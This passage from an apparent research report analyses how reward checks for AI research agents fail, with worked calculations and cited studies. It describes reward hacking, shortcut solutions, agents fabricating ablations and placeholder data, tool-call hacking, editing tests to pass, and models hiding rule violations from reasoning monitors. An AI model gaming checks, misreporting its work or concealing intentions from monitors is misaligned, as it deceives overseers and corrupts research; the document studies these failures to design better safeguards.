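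Unlike overloads on power lines, ethical violations usually have no natural unit, so somebody has to decide how many unreported analyses are as bad as one breach of privacy. An agent trained on the total will trade one for the other at that rate. *SiLR* partly prevents such trades by subtracting points for the line that has worsened most, whatever improvements the agent makes elsewhere. A developer could do something similar by scoring each research rule separately, so that careful statistics never reduce the penalty for using a patient's records without consent.

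## Missed violations, false alarms and when breaking the rules pays

If the compliance check never made mistakes, breaking a rule under the strict condition would never earn more reward than following it. But real checks miss some violations and reject some compliant attempts, so breaking a rule can earn more on average, even when the check is usually right.

Error rates for checks on ethical rules are hard to find, but researchers have measured them for a similar check that looks for invalid shortcuts in answers to science problems.

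### Right answers reached by shortcuts

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies "solution hacking". A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it uses a shortcut such as guessing or a numerical search instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. In one problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fitted, but didn't calculate the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Trying candidates would have been legitimate if the model had ruled out the others.

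In mathematics, physics and chemistry, the team found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition covers only right ones. On the two harder sets, GPT-4.1 used shortcuts for 44.1% of its right answers, the highest share among the eleven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

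The rates come from a detector in which three language models vote on each solution. Each model receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and no model evaluates its own solutions. To test the detector, the team had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without seeing its results. The published comparison covers 293 of these solutions, and the detector's results matched the experts' labels on 75.4% of them.

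Its false-alarm rate follows from three published percentages:

1. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions, and the detector caught 61.2% of those, which is 21.5% of all solutions.
2. The detector flagged 32.4% of all solutions, so the other 10.9% were false alarms.
3. The experts called 64.8% of the solutions clean, and 10.9 divided by 64.8 is about 17%.

The team's own counts give the same result. The detector wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions and missed 40 of 103 shortcuts. Because it misses more than it wrongly flags, they treat their rates as lower bounds.

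Many misses occurred because the judges did not or could not redo the scientific work. One model claimed it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the detector accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. The false alarms included honest mistakes that looked like fabrication and standard approximations that looked like cheating.

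*Right Answer, Wrong Method* has not been peer reviewed, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a separate study of invented references, rates that paper's validation as stronger than its own. One weakness of the validation in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is that only one expert labelled each solution, and the experts marked some cases as borderline.

### When a violation pays

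Let $q_c$ be the success rate of attempts that follow the rules and $q_v$ the success rate of attempts that break one. The check flags a share $d$ of violating attempts, its detection rate, and a share $f$ of compliant ones, its false-alarm rate. Under the strict condition, a success earns 1 if the check passes it, and every other attempt earns 0. A violation therefore pays if

$$q_v(1-d) > q_c(1-f).$$

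Suppose compliant attempts succeed 20% of the time and violating ones 60%, and the check is as accurate as Ren's detector, flagging 61% of violating attempts ($d = 0.61$) and 17% of compliant ones ($f = 0.17$). Violating attempts then earn a higher average reward (0.6 × 0.39 = 0.234) than compliant ones (0.2 × 0.83 = 0.166), even though the check flags violating attempts more than three times as often.

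A violation raises the expected reward when it multiplies the chance of success by more than $(1-f)/(1-d)$. The detector's accuracy varied considerably between subjects, so this threshold varies too.

| Subject | Shortcuts caught | False alarms | A violation pays if it multiplies success by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Physics | 58% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Chemistry | 44% | 25% | 1.3 |
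| All three | 61% | 17% | 2.1 |

In the marker search, adding records without consent raised the chance of success from 50% to 79%, a factor of 1.6. This would increase the expected reward under a check as weak as the one for chemistry, but not under the other checks. Skipping the correction for running 100 tests raised the chance of success from about 25% to 80%, a factor of 3.2. The mathematics check would barely deter this, and the other checks would not.

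This factor is hard to estimate from observed behaviour because models seem to take shortcuts mainly when they are stuck. By Ren's figures, Claude Opus 4.7's shortcut solutions were right about 43% of the time and its clean ones about 42%, but clean attempts at the problems where it took shortcuts would probably have succeeded much less often.

### How selection spreads violations

A policy can be rewarded for breaking the rules without calculating whether doing so raises its expected reward. If it breaks the rules in 30% of its attempts, with the same success and error rates as before, rewarded violations make up 0.3 × 0.234 = 0.070 of all attempts and rewarded compliant attempts make up 0.7 × 0.166 = 0.116. Violations are therefore about 38% of the rewarded attempts.

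If the developer trains the model to imitate its rewarded attempts, and the new model breaks rules as often as those attempts did, 38% of attempts will break the rules at the start of the next round. That share rises to 46%, 55% and 63% over three more rounds. Without any check, it would have reached 56% after the first round of training.

Group-relative training has the same tendency. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how the share $p$ of bad attempts changes when the reward contains errors:

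$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is a good attempt's chance of a reward minus a bad attempt's chance. Bad attempts die out if $J$ is positive, with errors in the reward only slowing this down, but they take over if $J$ is negative. The team saw the same reversal when they used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python.

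If violations count as bad attempts, $J$ in the illustration is 0.166 − 0.234 = −0.068, so violations would come to dominate. For the compliance check alone, $J$ would be 0.83 − 0.39 = 0.44, well above zero. $J$ becomes negative only because violations succeed at the task so much more often than compliant attempts, so a developer who tested the check separately from the task would miss the problem.

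Ren and colleagues suspect that training on final answers taught models to take shortcuts, because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, but they did not test this. Their comparison of model versions gives mixed evidence. Newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than Opus 4.7.

### Penalties that deter violations but not work

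The developer can also subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from every flagged attempt, successful or not. A compliant attempt then earns $0.166 - 0.17\lambda$ on average, and a violating one earns $0.234 - 0.61\lambda$. An idle attempt earns zero, assuming the check never flags it.

| Penalty λ | Compliant | Violating | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.166 | 0.234 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.081 | −0.071 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.038 | −0.498 | 0 |

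Complying earns more reward than violating once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15, and more than doing nothing as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.98. Above 0.98, an honest agent loses more reward to false alarms than it gains from its successes, and the policy can fall into the inaction trap.

The range shrinks as honest success becomes rarer. Some penalty works only if

$$\frac{q_c(1-f)}{f} > \frac{q_v(1-d)}{d},$$

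which in this example requires a compliant success rate of about 8% or more. If honest attempts succeeded only 5% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.44 to deter violations and stay below 0.24 to keep the agent working.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the success rates are invented and the error rates come from a check on exam answers, not on research ethics. The result also depends on how often the check is assumed to flag idle attempts. If it flagged them as often as it flags honest work, complying would earn more reward than idling at any penalty.

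The calculation also assumes that the check catches successful and unsuccessful violations equally often, which is probably too optimistic. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of the reasoning errors in the PRM800K solutions when the final answer was wrong but only 83% when it was right. If the same gap applied here and overall detection stayed at 61%, the check would catch about 57% of successful violations. Violating attempts would then earn 0.259 under the strict condition, and the smallest workable penalty would rise from 0.15 to 0.21.

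In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), reward models tended to score shortcuts higher than honest reasoning. Models that had received a hint containing the answer wrote justifications for it that often seemed more fluent than honest reasoning. A policy that learned a judge's weaknesses during training would lower the detection rate further.

### Rare, heavy penalties

Economists have studied a similar problem in criminal law. In an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With a gain $Y$, a probability of conviction $p$ and a punishment $F$, the expected utility is

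$$p\,U(Y-F) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ is the person's utility function. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product $pF$ matters. The cheapest policy is then to catch very few people and punish them very heavily, because police and courts are expensive while a larger fine costs almost nothing.

Becker notes that people with judicial experience usually think the probability of punishment deters more than its severity, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, points out that the model also implies an optimal amount of crime, because enforcement has a cost too. A developer with a limited budget for checks faces much the same tradeoff, although few people would call any number of consent violations optimal.

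An agent trained to maximize average reward resembles the risk-neutral offender. Suppose that in the illustration an infallible auditor examined 2% of the attempts about to be rewarded. A fine of about 14 times the reward for a success would make violations unprofitable, and honest agents would never be fined.

A larger fine can't make up for rare audits if the training program divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose an auditor catches one violation in the earlier group of eight, which had three violating successes and five compliant failures, and imposes an enormous fine. After scaling, that attempt scores about −2.65 and each of the other seven scores about +0.38, including the two undetected violations. A fine ten times larger gives the same scores. In a group with no audit, each violating attempt scores about +1.29 from the outcome reward. For training to discourage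 violations overall, the auditor would have to catch one in about two-thirds of such groups, whatever the fine. The chance of being caught matters more than the size of the fine here too, but the reason is the scaling rather than a preference for risk.

### Auditing a random sample

Real laboratories might need far fewer checks. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 labs that earned credit for positive results, true or false. Labs with more credit were more likely to have "child" labs that copied their methods. Carelessness spread because careless labs could test more hypotheses. Without audits, the false-positive rate climbed from 5% to its maximum of 67% in 99.8% of simulations. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented this in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

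But these audits worked mainly because the simulation assumed that an audited lab's parent and child labs would also become more careful. Human researchers might well react that way when an auditor visits a colleague. In reinforcement learning, however, an audit affects the policy only through the rewards it changes, so the 2% figure does not apply to it.

In the illustration, under the strict condition with no fines, auditors would have to examine more than 29% of the attempts about to be rewarded to make violations earn less than compliance on average. Examining half would cut the average reward for a violation to 0.117, below the 0.166 for compliance. Failed and flagged attempts earn no reward, so auditors could skip them. If 30% of attempts contain violations, half of the attempts due for a reward is about 9% of all attempts. For one of Ma's training runs, auditing that share would cut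 the reviewing time from 180 hours to about 17.

The auditors would need the logs and files as well as the write-up. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* points out that any lab can claim to use measures such as blinding, and that such claims are useful only if others can verify them.

### Asking more judges

If three checks had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 66% of violations and flag 8% of honest attempts. Violating the guidelines would still have a higher expected reward than complying (0.203 versus 0.185). Rejecting an attempt when any check flags it would catch 94% of violations and give compliance the higher expected reward (0.114 versus 0.036), but it would also reject 43% of honest attempts.

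In practice, judges' mistakes are correlated. Ren's detector already uses a panel of three judges, and its agreement with experts was 75.4%, compared with 71.6% for the single judge it replaced. The team conclude that the remaining errors are not random noise that voting could average out. When a weaker model replaced the judge barred from assessing its own work, agreement fell to 72.7%. Adding another language model that can't check the chemistry helps little, so a tool that can do the calculation, or access to the hospital's consent records, would probably help more than a fourth vote.

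### Appeals against a flag

A human reviewer could hear appeals against flags. If the reviewer cancelled every false alarm and upheld every correct flag, compliant attempts would earn 0.20 on average under the strict condition. Violations would still earn 0.234, because appeals don't affect the violations that the check missed. Appeals are more useful alongside a penalty, because once false alarms are cancelled, even a large penalty doesn't make doing nothing better than compliant work.

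The developer can also use a sample of appeals to measure the check's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a rule-based checker that sometimes rejected correct answers. They sent a random share of the rejected answers to a second, small language model, estimated the rate of wrongful rejections, and adjusted the training updates to correct for it. These models did nearly as well as models trained with error-free rewards.

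They also derive a correction for cases where both error rates are known. Applied to a compliance check, it replaces the verdict with

$$\hat C = \frac{A-(1-d)}{d-f},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the check passes the attempt and 0 if it flags it. With the detector's error rates, a pass counts as 1.39 and a flag as −0.89. Compliant attempts then average exactly 1 and violating ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect check.

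If the reward is $O \times \hat C$, where $O$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then on average compliant attempts earn 0.2 and violating ones earn nothing. Only flagged successes lose points, so compliance earns more than violation or idleness at any honest success rate above zero, including rates below 8%, where penalizing every flagged attempt cannot work. The disadvantage is that a failed attempt is never penalized, even if it opened thousands of records without consent. The correction also needs fairly accurate error rates, though it tolerates some inaccuracy. If the check caught only 57% of successful violations, those violations would earn about 0.06 on average, still well below 0.2.

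Cai and colleagues assume that errors do not depend on the content of an attempt, but the correction still worked fairly well in tests that broke this assumption. A developer would have to keep measuring the error rates during training. Because appeals reveal only false alarms, the developer would also have to audit some passed attempts to find missed violations.

### Credit for an honest failure

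In Becker's model, higher legal earnings reduce crime, as punishment does. The equivalent for a research agent is to give a small reward $c$ for a reported failure that passes the check. In the illustration, compliant attempts would earn $0.166 + 0.664c$ and violating ones $0.234 + 0.156c$. Violating attempts gain less from $c$ because they fail less often and the check catches many of them. Compliance earns more once $c$ exceeds about 0.13.

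An idle agent could collect the same credit by reporting that it found nothing. Honest work beats idleness only while the credit $c$ is below about 0.49, and if honest attempts succeeded 5% of the time, no value of $c$ would work.

Ren and colleagues tested something similar with instructions instead of rewards. They told three strong models not to use shortcuts, and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously, because a model without that option might hide its shortcuts. With the strictest instructions, shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and properly derived fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. In physics, however, it fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the models gave up on some problems they could have solved. Milder instructions that allowed legitimate enumeration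 still reduced shortcuts to 12.6% and left correct, properly derived answers at 35.1%.

No reward depended on these refusals. An agent rewarded for refusing would have more reason to give up early, so the reward should require evidence of real work. In the marker search, the agent could earn it by filing a specific plan before looking at the outcomes, running the planned tests on every permitted record, and reporting every test's result.

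## Meeting the criteria without following the guidelines

The calculations so far have treated the compliance check's error rates as fixed, but these rates change during training as the policy changes, even if nobody modifies the check. A check that catches 61% of violations at the start may catch far fewer later, once training has favoured the violations it misses.

### Why the gap widens

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compressed version of what people want. Whether an agent respected patients' consent depends on many facts, but the check reduces them to one score, so very different attempts can score the same. A careful review of each consent form and a sentence claiming such a review may both pass, and the sentence is much easier to produce. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being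 a good measure once it becomes a target.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Many training programs maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of attempt $y$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from it. The best policy under this objective gives each attempt a probability proportional to

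$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows stronger optimisation.

Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 attempts the starting model looks up each patient's consent. These attempts score 0.80 because an honest record includes some doubtful cases. In the remaining attempt, the model writes that all consents were valid without looking them up, and the check gives it 0.95.

| | Attempts that only claim to have looked | Average score | Attempts that really looked |
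|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.800 | 99.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.801 | 99.6% |
| β = 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.803 | 98.0% |
| β = 0.02 | 64% | 0.897 | 36% |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.950 | under 0.1% |

A developer who tested the check on 1,000 attempts before training would have found one mistake. After strong optimisation, the same check is wrong about almost every attempt, and the average score has gone up.

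Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. Likewise, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or wear out the machines in order to produce more.

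In the paper's main model, how burdensome an employee finds the work depends only on the total attention they give across all tasks. Paying more for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it. A fixed wage is sometimes the best contract, even when the employer can measure some of the output well.

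A fixed wage doesn't help much in reinforcement learning. Many teachers would presumably encourage curiosity without extra pay, but a constant reward doesn't favor one behavior over another, so the model keeps the habits it already had. Two of the economists' other conclusions are more useful: an employer can restrict what employees do instead of paying them for restraint, and can assign easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. In the marker search, a separate system could select the patients with valid consent and pass on only their records, so the research agent would have no consent review to fake. This wouldn't work for the reporting rule, because the agent that ran the analyses has to account for them.

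### High scores without better reasoning

The best direct evidence that policies exploit process scores comes from mathematics. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs from two developers. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, and a solution's overall score is the score of its last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, and the overall score is the lowest step score.

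The team had GPT-4o alter existing solutions, or the questions they answered, and measured how much the scores changed.

| Alteration | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
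| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs rightly ignored rewording. But Skywork's PRM deducted only 0.15 on average when a solution assumed, without justification, that two unknown numbers were both greater than 20. The paper's main text describes Skywork's PRM as reliably penalising the mismatched questions and Qwen's as mostly missing them, which fits poorly with these averages.

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a PRM that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They suspect that labellers tended to favour certain phrases and step lengths, and that the PRM learned those preferences along with the mathematics.

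Tiwari's team then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The only reward was the PRM's score. They summarise the result as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two PRMs produced quite different behaviour.

The score from Skywork's PRM rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like mathematics but were wrong. To measure how much of the gain in score came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematical content. On these problems, the original model had averaged 0.246 and the trained policy 0.641, but the trained policy's score fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% can't have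 been mostly better reasoning, because accuracy was near zero.

Before training, rewording had lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. That test used a larger version of the PRM, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a check can seem insensitive to style until a policy has optimised against it.

When a policy was trained with Qwen's process reward model (PRM), its PRM score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no error, a PRM that checks for errors did not penalise it.

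A model this small would have solved few AIME problems under any reward, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a stronger policy would behave. It does show that ordinary training can quickly expose the PRM's weaknesses, even when nobody is trying to attack it.

A conditional reward gives some protection, because an agent that writes only one harmless sentence has found no marker and earns nothing. The elaborate pattern is more dangerous because an agent could find a real marker in forbidden records and surround it with long, fluent passages about privacy, and testing the result would not reveal the violation.

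### Tool calls that change nothing

Research agents can also perform a required action and ignore the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web, document collections and databases. Developers usually reward such agents for using a valid format and giving the right answer. An agent can earn both rewards by making well-formed searches and then answering from what the model learned in training.

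The team call this tool-call hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high reward although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned. They describe two signs of it. The agent may settle on one or two tools whatever the question, as their comparison agent increasingly did during training, or its reasoning and answer may stay the same when someone changes the content of the search results. In the marker search, an agent could query the consent register for every patient and then use all the records whatever the register returned, and a check that looks only for the query would pass it.

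Proof-of-Use gives each search result an identifier. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it relied on. A program gives +1 if the declaration is consistent and the identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could satisfy this by citing any genuine result, so the training program also picks a step and replaces the cited text with something irrelevant. The reward for this test is

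$$R = s\,(q' - q),$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the probabilities of a "helpful" verdict before and after the change, and $s$ is −1. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the agent earns nothing. When the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program instead inserts a relevant-looking passage and sets $s$ to +1, so that the agent earns a reward if the probability rises.

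A judge model also scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, the training program shifts weight from this score to whether the answer is correct.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent this way and compared it with one that had the same tools but only the usual rewards. Their agent was more accurate on all seven question sets, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant tool also reduced its accuracy less. On a set of biomedical questions, the Proof-of-Use agent fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while a conventionally trained agent fell from 38.9% to 31.8%. The team had first fine-tuned their agent on examples written by GPT-5, but a version trained only on those examples did far worse, so the examples alone can't account for the result.

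Accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether an agent uses its evidence. The replacement test covers the agent's verdict on the evidence but not what it does next, so an agent could learn to give sensible verdicts and still answer from memory. Because the inserted passages may be false, the reward could also make an agent more credulous.

A developer could adapt the test to consent by changing some patients' consent status in a copy of the register and rerunning the selection step. An agent that used the register would drop those patients. This would test an action instead of a stated opinion, but it is only a proposal.

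### Invented, omitted and selected results

Most evidence about agents that write whole papers comes from observing finished systems. The studies below didn't train an agent on a compliance check, so they show what agents do under pressure to complete a task, not what they learn from a process reward.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes the closest case to gaming a check. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved. Even after the developers explicitly told it not to invent data or results, the agent tended to do so unless they also gave it enough correct information about the real experiments. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't reliably detect this, and a human author would have to go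 through the result files to find it.

Failed code can have the same effect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses in which agents generated placeholder data after their experiments crashed, then continued as if the analysis had worked.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about wrong numbers in papers written by research agents, collects other findings. On the MLR-Bench benchmark, coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the inspected cases. This isn't a rate of deliberate invention, because it includes invalidated results. Another project recorded 114 integrity failures, most of them claims about work that never took place or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

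An agent can also mislead readers with real numbers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) points out that automated systems can produce many candidates quickly and keep the most favourable. If the measured accuracies of twenty equally good methods vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is. To trace such selection, the project required each system to keep a version-controlled log of every trial.

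Not every study found misconduct. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and code and found that the agents gave up their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Seven of eleven respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick results or search for a significant one. Subagents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The study covered only two projects, so it shows that agents can report honestly in a good set-up, but not that they usually do.

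### Four ways to pass in the marker search

These findings suggest four ways in which an agent could satisfy the checks for the marker search while breaking the guidelines.

| Failure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty gesture | The agent queries the consent register and ignores the answer | Documented in trained question-answering agents |
| Plan written after the analysis | The agent tries twelve analyses and then files a plan for the one that worked | A recognised form of misconduct, but conjecture as a result of process rewards |
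| False or incomplete record | The agent omits ninety-nine tests or invents a validation study | Documented in research agents, without training on a compliance check |
| Violation spread over several steps | Each script corrects only for its own tests | Conjecture |

The check has to examine the work itself, not the agent's description of it, to catch an empty gesture. It can compare the patients in the dataset with the consent register, much as the hardened checks in the SciencePRM project examined variables in memory. The evidence from *Jr. AI Scientist* supports looking at result files, since the text of the paper revealed nothing. But a file may look the same whether or not the agent exercised judgement. For example, if every patient in a batch happens to have valid consent, the dataset doesn't show whether the agent checked.

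*RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting misconduct by research agents, defines the late plan as a design change that depends on the results. It covers changing a method, a selection criterion or a registered hypothesis after seeing results, and presenting the new design as the original plan. Disclosing the change is honest, but by this definition it doesn't make the new design pre-registered. Withholding outcome data until the agent has filed a plan prevents the simplest version. However, an agent that remembers the outcomes from an earlier attempt can still base its plan on them, and the timestamps will be in the right order.

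*RIDAR* also separates fabrication, in which no real run produced the result, from selective reporting, in which the agent leaves out unfavourable results it did obtain. To detect fabrication, the checker looks for a run that produced the number, but to detect selective reporting it needs the full, protected list of runs.

Steps that are harmless on their own can together violate a guideline, and a judge can miss this even when the record is complete. Suppose an agent splits 100 statistical tests between ten scripts, and each script corrects for multiple comparisons among only its own ten tests. A judge that scores one script at a time could pass all ten, although the corrections are far too weak for 100 tests. Similarly, an agent could identify a patient by linking two permitted tables, neither of which identifies the patient alone. The remedy is to check the whole attempt, for example by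 counting all the tests together and following each record into every file derived from it, but this only catches combinations that somebody thought to look for.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that an agent can't gain extra credit by adding steps the PRM scores highly. One training example had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The planning steps scored well, so summing gave the first planning step a credit of 2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Training on such credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

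On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. Training with the lowest score instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The paper gives the average after this training as 49.3%, although its five benchmark figures average 48.3%. By either figure, the model did about as well as one trained on final answers, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in around 30% as many steps.

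But at about step 270 this version failed too. The PRM's score kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model had started writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. An empty answer has no bad step, so taking the lowest step score can't penalise it. In *Reward Under Attack*, the score from Qwen's PRM was already the lowest step score, and the policy's output still collapsed into one sentence.

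A small amount of information about real results helped. When Cheng and colleagues added answer checks for 800 of their 8,000 problems, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the lead over training on answers alone came from one benchmark, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%. Combining the two signals doesn't always help this much. Liu and colleagues report that in another project, PAPO, multiplying the process score by the outcome reward improved on outcomes alone only marginally and inconsistently.

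A correct answer doesn't show whether patients consented, so the marker search would need a different kind of known case. In a tenth of the tasks, the developer could use invented patients whose consent status is certain and whose records a program can track exactly. Neither this method nor PURE would catch a violation spread over individually acceptable steps unless the check examined the steps together.

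### Measurements that never become rewards

Cheng's team noticed the failure at step 270 because they recorded whether answers were right even in runs that did not reward correctness. From the PRM's score alone, training would have appeared to be going well. For a research agent, developers could leave a human audit, a second judge or a set of planted records out of the reward, and watch whether the results of that check diverge from the rewarded score.

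A developer can also use these measurements to decide when to stop training. Early stopping means keeping a version of the policy from before the decline. It would have helped in the SciencePRM project, where success with the learned judge peaked early and then declined. Cheng's team saved a version every 50 steps and reported the best one. In a run with doubled process rewards, however, collapse came only five updates after the first warning signs, so a developer who looks only at the saved versions may notice too late. Early stopping also can't help in a run like the one with Qwen's PRM, where the policy learned to exploit the score almost immediately.

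Choosing a version by its audit results can also make those results misleading. Suppose a developer saves twenty versions, each of which breaks a rule in 5% of attempts, and auditors examine 50 attempts from each. If the attempts are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version will show no violations in the audit. A developer who picks that version should have it audited again on new attempts before believing the result.

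### Updating the check

A developer who discovers an exploit can change the check and continue training. Cheng's team recommend retraining the PRM along with the policy, but they left this for future work. In the run that collapsed within five updates, the answer checker was accepting long, highly repetitive solutions as correct. As a smaller correction, the team added a rule that gave these solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

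Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. If the check reads the agent's written reasoning, training may also teach the agent to hide its intentions there. Tiwari's team suggest, but did not test, combining PRMs with different weaknesses. According to Liu and colleagues, combining several reward models makes it harder to fool all of them at once but doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

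A developer can test whether an update fixed a known exploit by running the new check on saved attempts that contain it. The developer should also rescore honest attempts, because a stricter check may reject them. The saved attempts contain only tricks the policy has already learned, so auditors still have to examine what the policy does after training on the new check.

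## Using a model's written reasoning to decide its reward

Some research guidelines depend on what the researcher knew or intended, which actions alone may not reveal. In the marker search, suppose the agent drops twenty patients from the analysis. The code could be identical whether it dropped them because their blood samples had spoiled or because they weakened the result. Most current models write out their reasoning before and between actions, and this text, called a chain of thought (CoT), may contain the reason. A developer who wants to reward honesty will be tempted to let the judge read the CoT and withhold the reward if the reason is bad.

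### What the reward favours

An agent's written reasoning only has to look acceptable to pass the judge, whether or not it guides what the agent does. An agent that has been dropping inconvenient patients can therefore pass by stopping, or by continuing to drop them without mentioning why.

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 30% of its attempts and admits this in its reasoning in 95% of those. The judge reads only the reasoning, rejects every attempt with such an admission, and passes the rest. As in the earlier illustration, attempts that follow the rules succeed 20% of the time and attempts that break one succeed 60% of the time. The developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate its rewarded attempts.

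| | Attempts that break a rule | Attempts the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 28.5% |
| After round 1 | 6% | 0% |
| After round 2 | 16% | 0% |
| After round 3 | 37% | 0% |
| After round 4 | 63% | 0% |

The first round removes four-fifths of the violations. But in 1.5% of the original attempts, the agent broke a rule without mentioning it, and these attempts earn three times as much reward on average as honest ones. Their share keeps growing, and the judge finds nothing to reject.

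The illustration assumes that the agent succeeds just as often when it doesn't mention the violation. Some violations take planning, and an agent that can't plan one in writing may carry it out badly. If unmentioned violations succeeded less than 20% of the time, training would eliminate them.

### OpenAI's experiment with coding agents

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstration of this effect, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used the reasoning only for monitoring. GPT-4o checked for cheating while OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced model on coding tasks. The model being trained had found two ways to get past the tests in nearly every task. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for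 one that read only its actions and outputs.

The team then trained a less advanced model with a reward that depended partly on its reasoning. In each task, the agent had to repair a small codebase so that all its tests passed. The agent was told not to change the tests, but it was able to. An attempt counted as cheating if all the tests passed at the end but at least one failed after the team undid the agent's changes to the tests.

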